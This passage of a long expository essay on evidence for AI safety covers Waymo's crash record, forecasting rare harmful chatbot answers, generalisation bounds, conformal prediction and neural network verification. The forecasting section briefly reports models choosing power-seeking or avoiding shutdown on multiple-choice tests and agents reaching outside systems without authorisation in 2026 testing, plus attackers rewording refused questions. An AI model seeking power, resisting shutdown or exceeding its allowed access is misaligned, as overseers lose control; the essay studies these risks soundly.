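without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Even this assumes a perfect record. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, and researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting it, the distance would be about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate of reported injuries.

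Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and suggested pilot services as an intermediate step. They also warned that a car safer than today's drivers may not be safer than those of the next decade, because the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### Waymo's service record

Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered the distance in the first calculation. Its *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares Waymo's crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The table gives the crash counts implied by the published percentages, with 95% intervals calculated from the number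 of Waymo crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count and treat the human figure as exact. Getting that figure right is the hard part, as Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* also points out.

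Waymo did the analysis itself. Its crash data come from reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and the data for human drivers come from police records. The company counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that the regulator estimates go unreported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes its cars look worse. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed, because police records don't count such vehicles.

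The comparison is worth taking seriously despite Waymo's interest in the result. The company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its method passed peer review for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports the same conclusion without using mileage figures, by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers.

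The average human driver may be a low standard for comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared damage claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in that study Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference. The study doesn't isolate sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says that nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

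The overall reduction also varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and those 88 were nearly half of all its injury crashes.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough for a significant result on deaths, so it includes them with serious injuries and doesn't report them separately. At the national rate in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would barely show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Figures for single cities can mislead for the same reason. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, its true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, compared with 0.22 for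 human drivers, so the Atlanta figure is compatible with no improvement.

The record is also little evidence about places where the cars have hardly driven. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its mileage on them is still limited, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record does not apply to other companies' cars either. In an early comparison for San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that cars from Cruise, a rival, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

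Service can reveal faults that testing missed. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the truck's path because the truck faced one way and moved another. Trial and error worked well here, since the collisions caused only minor damage and no injuries, and Waymo updated the whole fleet within about a month and then filed a recall. But the second collision also shows a problem with calculating failure rates as if crashes were independent. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a situation that makes one car fail will probably make the others fail too.

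### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A test of 1,000 questions that produces no bad answers can still show which questions came closest to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to identify these near misses for chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. The researchers call the chance of a bad answer to a given question its elicitation probability.

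The method predicts how high the worst probability will be among many more questions. It first turns each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out the tiny probabilities so that they are easier to compare. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test. Let S(ψ) be the share of questions that score above ψ. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line at the top end:

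log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten points, then extend the line to S(ψ) = 1/n, where the worst of n questions should fall. They convert the score at that point back into a probability.

For example, suppose that the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks it by another third, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. A developer could therefore predict, from a test with no visible failures, that the worst of 100,000 questions would draw a bad answer about once in 60 attempts.

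To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to Claude models from 2024. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the results on separate sets of up to 90,000.

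The forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This second difference is probably more important for safety, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model too soon.

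The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n questions gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance of getting at least one bad answer can be high even if no single question is likely to draw one. With 100,000 questions that each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a bad answer, it is 63%.

These results are encouraging because the researchers tested the extrapolation against larger samples, which nobody could do for the 23rd bug in a flight program. But the tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while chatbots answer billions of questions a day. Jones and colleagues think that going further would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because a line through ten points depends heavily on which questions were in the sample, and it can't reflect a separate kind of failure that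 only one question in 10 million triggers. The forecasts also assume that future questions will be of the same kind as those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the question would break that assumption, and the researchers did not test that case.

They also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, but measured this with multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can act. In 2026, several developers' own agents reached real outside systems without authorisation during testing. Multiple-choice answers don't measure how often a model would do that. The formula for combined risk also requires runs to be independent, so it would not hold for agents that influence one another.

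The method could suit a photo labeller, because a classifier already gives every photograph of a person a score for "gorilla". A developer could use the highest scores in a sample to estimate how many photographs it would take for one to cross the threshold. It could do this while a blocklist kept the label hidden, and would see scores approaching the threshold before anyone was shown an offensive label. It would still have to collect photographs like those of its users.

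### Updates and changing conditions

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same during the count. When Waymo corrected the fault with the towed truck, the miles already recorded had been driven by software that was no longer in use. Its published comparison still pools the miles from every release. The company says that splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that researchers have long pooled versions when studying features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but the good results of older releases could mask a bad new one for a while.

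How long a worse software release could go undetected depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo's total mileage grew from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, or about 3.9 million miles a week. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. The fleet would cover that distance in under four weeks. To show the same for deaths, compared with the national rate, the release would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take about 16 months, and the company may well change the software again before then. Waymo approves releases using a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and treats the driving record as a later check on that argument.

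Some of the old evidence presumably carries over when an update changes only a small part of a system. For a neural network, it is hard to say how much, because retraining can unintentionally change other behaviour, as it did in the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues compared.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. The rule of three requires future cases to be like past ones. So does conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to single predictions. Regulators who accept service records have to ask how closely the old use matches the new one. Before 2020, a company could have checked billions of everyday photographs and found almost no hand-held thermometers like the one Google's labeller later misidentified as a gun.

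## Statistical guarantees and the assumptions they need

Counting failures on test cases doesn't use the million or more labelled pictures a model was trained on. Statistical learning theory, which Soviet mathematicians began to develop in the 1960s, tries to draw conclusions from those pictures too. Its central results are generalisation bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that such bounds are hard to get because developers use the same data both to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy. A model chosen for its fit to certain pictures will usually look more accurate on those pictures than on others.

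### The bound for a finite set of models

It is easiest to begin with a model that somebody fixed before looking at the data. Let R be its true error, meaning the share of all relevant pictures that it would get wrong, and let R̂ be its error on a sample of n pictures. If the pictures are independent draws from the same source, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the model looks better on the sample than it really is by more than ε:

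P(R > R̂ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Training picks its model from a set H of possible ones, after looking at the data. The chance that at least one model in H looks too good by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

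This guarantee holds for every model in the set at once, so it holds for the one that training produces, however training works. It also requires no assumptions about what the pictures show. But the guarantee is weaker when training could have produced more models, because the term ln|H| grows with their number.

A computer can represent only finitely many networks of a given size. Suppose a network has 10 million weights of 32 bits each, or 320 million bits. There are 2 to the power of 320 million such networks, so ln|H| is about 222 million. With 1.2 million training images, roughly the number in ImageNet, the theorem's square-root term is about 9.6. The theorem therefore limits the error on new pictures to the training error plus 960 percentage points. This bound is correct but vacuous, since no model can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

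Suppose that the developers can compress the trained network into a file of 500,000 bits, using a method they chose in advance. There are far fewer such files, so the gap falls to about 38 percentage points. If the compressed network gets 5% of the training pictures wrong, it will get at most 43% of new ones wrong, which is informative for a task with 1,000 labels. Reducing the gap to 10 points would take a file of about 35,000 bits, the size of a page or two of plain text. The bound covers only the compressed network, which may make different mistakes from the original.

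*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) sets out a more flexible version of the bound, which gives each possible model h a weight P(h) before training and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Models with short descriptions get more weight and therefore a tighter bound. A developer needs only the training error, the number of examples and the size of the stored model file to compute it.

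### Why a fresh test certifies better

Suppose instead that the developers keep back 50,000 pictures and test the finished network on them once. Because they fixed the network before looking at these pictures, the set H contains one model and ln|H| is zero. At 95% confidence the margin is √(ln 20 / 100,000), or about 0.005. This margin of half a percentage point applies to the full network and is much smaller than the 38 points that remained after drastic compression.

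The drawback is that pictures used for testing can't be used for training. This matters when labelled data are scarce, but 50,000 pictures are only about 4% of ImageNet. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) likewise proposes bounds based on validation data to get tight guarantees for deep learning in general. Validation data are examples kept out of training.

Strictly, developers can use a test set only once, but the formula shows how much reuse widens the margin of error. If they test 1,000 finished networks on the same 50,000 pictures and release the best, the margin only doubles, to about 0.01. The calculation no longer applies once they design new networks in response to the scores, although Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of this had distorted the ImageNet rankings.

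As long as conditions stay the same, testing a network on new data gives a better guarantee than a bound computed from its training data. Such bounds are interesting mainly because they may explain why a network that fits its training images also works on others.

### Memorised labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can learn training pictures that have been given random labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network that has memorised random labels has zero training error but will be wrong on 90% of new pictures, because the labels had no pattern to learn. The same kind of network trained on the real labels also gets nearly all its training pictures right, but it does well on new ones. A bound that depends only on the kind of network and the number of pictures must cover both cases, so it has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training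 error and error on new pictures. Older theories, which rate a family of models by its capacity to fit arbitrary labels, therefore could not explain why networks trained on real labels do well on new pictures.

The two cases differ in file size. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels has to store about 166,000 bits about them, because anyone with the network and the pictures could recover the labels. Those bits alone make the gap in the bound more than 100 points. A network that has learned real patterns can fit in a much smaller file.

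Wilson concludes that mathematicians had the right theory decades ago and that deep learning is less mysterious than people think. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise if it is biased towards simple solutions. He gets the same behaviour from a 150th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a sensible curve to orderly data but can also fit pure noise perfectly. This is a good argument that the ability to memorise doesn't prevent generalisation. However, someone relying on a particular network still needs a numerical bound on its error, and for years the available bounds were too loose to guarantee anything.

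Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a useful bound in 2017 for a network with many more weights than training examples. They used PAC-Bayes, which adds random noise to the weights and bounds the average error of the noisy networks. In place of ln|H|, the bound contains a measure of how far the distribution of noisy networks is from one the researchers chose before training. If a network still works with noisy weights, its weights can be specified less precisely, so a shorter description is enough. However, the guarantee applies to the noisy networks, and a developer would normally release the one without noise.

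### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to extend guarantees to the networks that people use. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) does this for ordinary networks by using a simpler substitute model that has a guarantee. The real network's error is at most the substitute's error plus the share of pictures on which the two disagree. Measuring disagreement takes only unlabelled pictures, which are easy to collect. For ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, an older kind of bound based on the size of the weights gave an upper limit of 3.8 × 10²¹% on the error. The new method's limit was 35.1% with a compressed substitute, 28.1% with a noisy one, and 17.4% with a substitute trained on a random part of the data and checked on the rest, which is in effect a held-out test.

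Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train five extra copies of a network, each on four-fifths of the data. They classify each picture left out of a copy's training by the labels of the training pictures with the most similar values in that copy's last hidden layer. Their bound on the full network's error adds together the error of this nearest-neighbour method, its disagreement with the copy, and the copy's disagreement with the full network. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4%. They could get a tighter bound by scoring each copy directly on the left-out pictures, but the nearest-neighbour step helps explain the result. When they broke up the grouping of similar pictures inside a network, it still memorised its training set but no longer generalised.

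Earlier bounds for language models applied to compressed versions of the models. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) leave the model unchanged and bound its average loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their upper limit on GPT-2 Small's loss is about the loss from guessing at random among 29,000 tokens instead of all 50,000. They acknowledge that an ordinary bound computed from held-out data would be tighter, but defend theirs on the grounds that it links generalisation to the model's internal structure.

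*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) studies a hate-speech filter, the case closest to offensive labels, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answers a fixed question about each online comment. The analysis treats the question, or prompt, as the model and gives natural wording more weight than unusual wording. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best limit. A much longer prompt had a lower training error (8.7% compared with 13.1%), but its limit was 163% and it did slightly worse on new comments.

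Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the compression approach to training by reward. They train a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then transfer its skill to a student model, whose differences from the original model fit in a tiny file. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the reward-trained model's accuracy, and the guarantee applies only to the student.

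| Model and quantity | Limit | For comparison | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, error on CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 5.8% measured | The network as trained |
| ResNet-50, error on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.6% | 99% by guessing | The network as trained |
| DINOv2, error on ImageNet | 23.1% | 20.9% measured | A nearest-neighbour substitute for the usual classifier |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, error on hate speech | 46.8% | 11.2% measured | The unmodified model with one prompt |
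| GPT-2 Small, bits per token | 14.84 | 15.62 by guessing | The unmodified model |
| Gemma-2B, bits per token | 13.60 | 17.97 by guessing | The unmodified model |
| Qwen3.5-4B after reward training, accuracy | 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy | 9 to 51 points above the original model | The compressed student |

The limits of 17.4% and 23.1% are close to the measured errors because they come from held-out pictures. Limits that rely on training data can be much looser. The hate-speech limit of 46.8%, which holds with 90% confidence, is barely better than tossing a coin. The researchers had 160 comments for that prompt, and a fresh test on 160 comments would have had a margin of 8.5 points at the same confidence. The reward-training bound also takes the original Qwen model as given. If its makers had already trained it on some of these questions, which is hard to rule out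 for public data, the theorem would not strictly apply.

One result looks much stronger than the others, but it shouldn't count as a guarantee until someone settles a problem with its theorem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports upper limits of 30% to 46% on the true error of 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, whose measured errors are 12% to 30%. The method divides the space of pictures into 200 regions and counts the training pictures in each. The formula then adds about 26.5 points to the training error, an amount that doesn't depend on the network. A lookup table that stored ImageNet's training pictures with random labels would have a training error of zero, so the formula would limit its true error to 26.5%, yet the table would be wrong on 99.9% of new pictures. The theorem's stated conditions, independent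 examples and a bounded loss, don't exclude such a table, so either the theorem needs another condition or its proof contains a mistake. Bazinet and colleagues objected separately that the method gave a limit of about 91% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

### Conformal prediction

All these bounds give one error rate for a whole model. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed, gives each picture a set of labels with a stated chance of including the right one. For a photo labeller it works like this:

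1. The developer trains the classifier as usual and sets aside n other photographs with known labels, the calibration set.
2. For each of these photographs, the developer records one minus the score that the classifier gave to the right label. A high number means that the classifier did badly.
3. To allow an error rate of α, the developer sorts the numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
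4. For a new photograph, the product returns every label that scores at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration photographs and an error rate of 10%, q is the 900th number. If q is 0.7, the product returns every label with a score of 0.3 or more. A clear picture may get only "dog", while a blurred one gets "dog", "wolf" and "sheep".

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration set, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions when all the numbers are sorted together. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900 out of 1,000, and in that case the list includes the right label. This proof doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or the classifier to be good, though a poor classifier produces longer lists.

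This coverage is an average over all photographs. Suppose that 5% of photographs show dark-skinned people in dim light. If the sets include the right label for only 33% of these photographs but 93% of the rest, the overall coverage is still 90%, so the guarantee still holds. A developer can calibrate separately for each group to give each its own guarantee. This requires enough photographs of every group, and someone has to decide which groups to separate and who belongs to each.

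Very low error rates need very large calibration sets. The position in step 3 can't be higher than n, so n + 1 must be at least 1/α. For an error rate of one in a million, the developer needs 999,999 photographs. With fewer, no recorded number is high enough, and only the set that contains every label has guaranteed coverage.

The same reasoning can limit how often a system applies one offensive label to people. A developer could collect n photographs of people, find the highest score that "gorilla" received on any of them, and display the label only when a new photograph scores higher. The chance that a new photograph of a person gets the label is then at most 1/(n + 1). That limit is an average over the possible calibration sets. For 95% confidence in the particular threshold, the rule of three raises it to about 3/n. If 2 billion of the 6 billion photographs that Google Photos receives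 each day show people, even a one-in-a-million chance would allow about 2,000 such labels a day.

### Seldonian algorithms

A developer who computes an error limit can still ignore it. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed making the limit part of the learning algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states the unwanted behaviour as a function g of the model, which is above zero when the behaviour exceeds the permitted level, and chooses a probability δ. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

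P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate that is accurate and likely to meet the limit. It uses the other part for a safety test, which computes an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Thomas and colleagues tried this on predicting students' grades without favouring either sex and on setting insulin doses for simulated patients.

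For a photo labeller, the user might require that at most one in 10,000 photographs of people gets an animal label, with 95% confidence. The safety test would need about 30,000 photographs of people without an error, or 47,000 with one error. To apply the limit separately to each of FairFace's seven racial categories, with 95% confidence in all seven together, the developer would need about 49,000 photographs per category without an error. That is nearly 350,000 in all, which a large company could collect. A model like the version of CLIP that gave animal labels to 4.9% of portraits would fail within the first few hundred photographs.

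If its labeller fails the test, a company could still release it with the animal labels switched off for any picture that might show a person, and restore them when a later model passes. The blocklist would then have a published condition for its removal, which Google's has never had.

The guarantee depends on how people respond to a failed test. Suppose a model exceeds the limit and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A team that keeps retesting it on fresh photographs has a better than even chance of getting a pass within 14 attempts, so the allowed chance of a false pass has to cover all the attempts together. The user also has to name each harm beforehand, which is a difficulty for Russell's penalties too.

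### The no-free-lunch theorem

Every method so far needs some assumption, and David Wolpert showed in 1996 that no method can do without one. His result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, is that all learning algorithms have the same error on inputs outside their training data if we average over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

Three new photographs, each with two possible labels, can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever an algorithm predicts, one of the eight labellings agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. Averaged over the eight labellings, the algorithm gets one and a half right, the same as if it had tossed a coin. Its training pictures make no difference, because all eight labellings fit them equally well.

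The theorem shows that no learning method beats the others on every conceivable problem, and that training data alone can't guarantee anything about unseen pictures. It doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice. Almost all the labellings in that average have no pattern, so two nearly identical photographs of a dog are as likely to get different labels as the same one. In practice, similar photographs usually have the same label, so a method that prefers simple patterns can do far better on them than one that doesn't.

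The theorem also doesn't contradict the bound for a finite set. If the labels have no pattern, a model stored in a short file can't fit a large training set, so its training error would be high and the bound would correctly give a high limit. If such a model does fit a million labelled pictures, that is evidence of a pattern in their source. To apply the pattern to new pictures, we have to assume that they will come from the same source.

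### The assumption of unchanged conditions

The bounds, the held-out test, conformal prediction and the Seldonian safety test all depend on this assumption. Most versions require every example to be an independent draw from one fixed source. Conformal prediction needs only the slightly weaker condition that every order of the examples was equally likely.

Photographs often violate the independence assumption, because people take them in bursts and a labeller can repeat one mistake across a series, as Google's did with Jacky Alciné's concert pictures. If 30,000 test photographs come from 300 people who each supplied 100 similar ones, the test may provide little more information than 300 independent photographs would, and the margins above would be far too narrow. Sampling one photograph from each of 30,000 people avoids this problem.

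A change in the data's source is harder to deal with. According to Grote and colleagues, the theory then gives no guarantee, and developers have to return to trial and error. For example, the best model that Recht and colleagues examined scored about 11 points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test than on the original, a drop about 20 times the half-point margin for a test on 50,000 pictures.

If the change is limited, part of the guarantee still holds. Suppose that a share d of the new photographs are of a kind missing from the old source and the rest are like the old ones. The new error is then at most the old error plus d. If 2% of the new photographs are unfamiliar, this limit rises from 10% to 12% for an old error of 10%, but from one in a million to about one in 50 for an old error of one in a million. The strictest guarantees are therefore the most fragile. To keep a guarantee of one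 error in a million, a developer would have to know that fewer than one new photograph in a million is of an unfamiliar kind, which no number of old photographs can show.

Developers can also collect labelled examples from the new conditions. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound for this case that has no penalty for model size, so it amounts to an ordinary held-out test on the new data. This approach works only after somebody has noticed the change in conditions.

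Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that it is circular to expect conditions to stay similar enough because they usually have in the past, since inferring future cases from past ones is the step that needs support. Learning theory can't provide that support because its theorems assume that the examples come from the same source.

They recommend a weaker aim that avoids the circle, which they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Run several methods side by side and average their predictions, with more weight on those that have done better so far. With m methods, after n rounds, the success rate of the average is at most

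1.78 √(ln m / n)

below that of the best method. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, that is about 8.5 percentage points. The result holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent designs, so it needs no assumption that conditions stay the same. But it guarantees only a result close to that of the best method available, and somebody has to find out the right answer after each round. A photo service rarely does, and if all ten methods mislabel the same people, the average will mislabel them too.

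## Mathematical proofs about a single trained network

Statistical guarantees depend on where the new photographs come from. A proof about the network itself can avoid this dependence, because a trained network is a fixed calculation whose weights stay the same when its users change. Such a proof covers every input in a stated set, including rare inputs and those chosen by an attacker. The two main methods are exact verification, which works from the network's weights, and randomised smoothing, which needs only the network's answers to many noisy copies of an input.

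### Exact verification of a small network

An exact verifier takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. It returns either a proof that the output meets the condition for every allowed input or a counterexample, an allowed input whose output does not meet it.

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

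h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, −x),  y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. We can't test every input, because there are infinitely many. The crudest method looks at each neuron separately. Since h₁ and h₂ can each be as high as 1, this method only shows that y is at most 2, which is too weak. So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete.

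If we ask instead whether y always stays below 0.9, the first case gives a counterexample, x = 0.95, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best current verifiers avoid most of this by putting a straight line over each neuron. When a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above (z + 1)/2. For our network this gives

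y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and the proof needs no cases. In a deep network, the lines fit more loosely with each layer, so the verifier computes a bound and, if it is too loose, splits a neuron into its two cases and recomputes the bound.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduce the splitting another way in *Reluplex*, and illustrate their method on a network with two hidden neurons like these. Their program searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard technique for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits a neuron into cases only after five such repairs. On real networks, after the program had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

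### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which engineers feared was too large for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between the tested ones.

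The team checked ten properties. For example, they proved that 42 networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation where another aircraft is directly ahead, which took about 11 hours of computing. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Another check produced an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the team planned to retrain the network.

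One failed check turned out to be a mistake in the specification, even though experts had written it for a system with five well-understood inputs. The property required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. This behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn.

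### Why exact checking is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. The hard part of the proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Represent true by 1 and false by 0, and replace "B is false" by 1 − B. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three options in a condition, one ReLU neuron computes

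1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one option holds and 0 otherwise. Add up these values for all n conditions. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons force each input to be very close to 0 or 1.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody has found a method that solves them all quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the result concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to check may be much easier. Checking a counterexample is quick because it takes only one run of the network, but a proof that none exists can be extremely long.

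### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools. The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

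| Task | Weights in each network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screening questions put to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet pictures (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
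| VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools resolved all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question, including those on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. The VGG-16 result is also impressive, because the network has 138 million weights and was once a leading image classifier. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers in the competition, which use the same basic design as today's chatbots, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about them unresolved.

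In the picture tasks, each question is about one picture and small changes to it, such as altering every colour value by at most one step out of 255. The organisers of several tasks removed pictures that simple methods could handle, so these success rates don't measure the share of ordinary pictures a verifier could certify.

Another set of tests in the same report gives that share for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, the better of two such networks had a proven accuracy of 35.5%. This is a lower limit on its accuracy under attack, whereas RobustBench's figure of about 74% for a leading model is an upper limit on that model's. The figures come from different networks, so the true value for either one needn't lie between them. Being easy to verify also came with lower ordinary accuracy, as the network got only 57.2% of unaltered pictures right,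 compared with about 94% for the model on the leaderboard.

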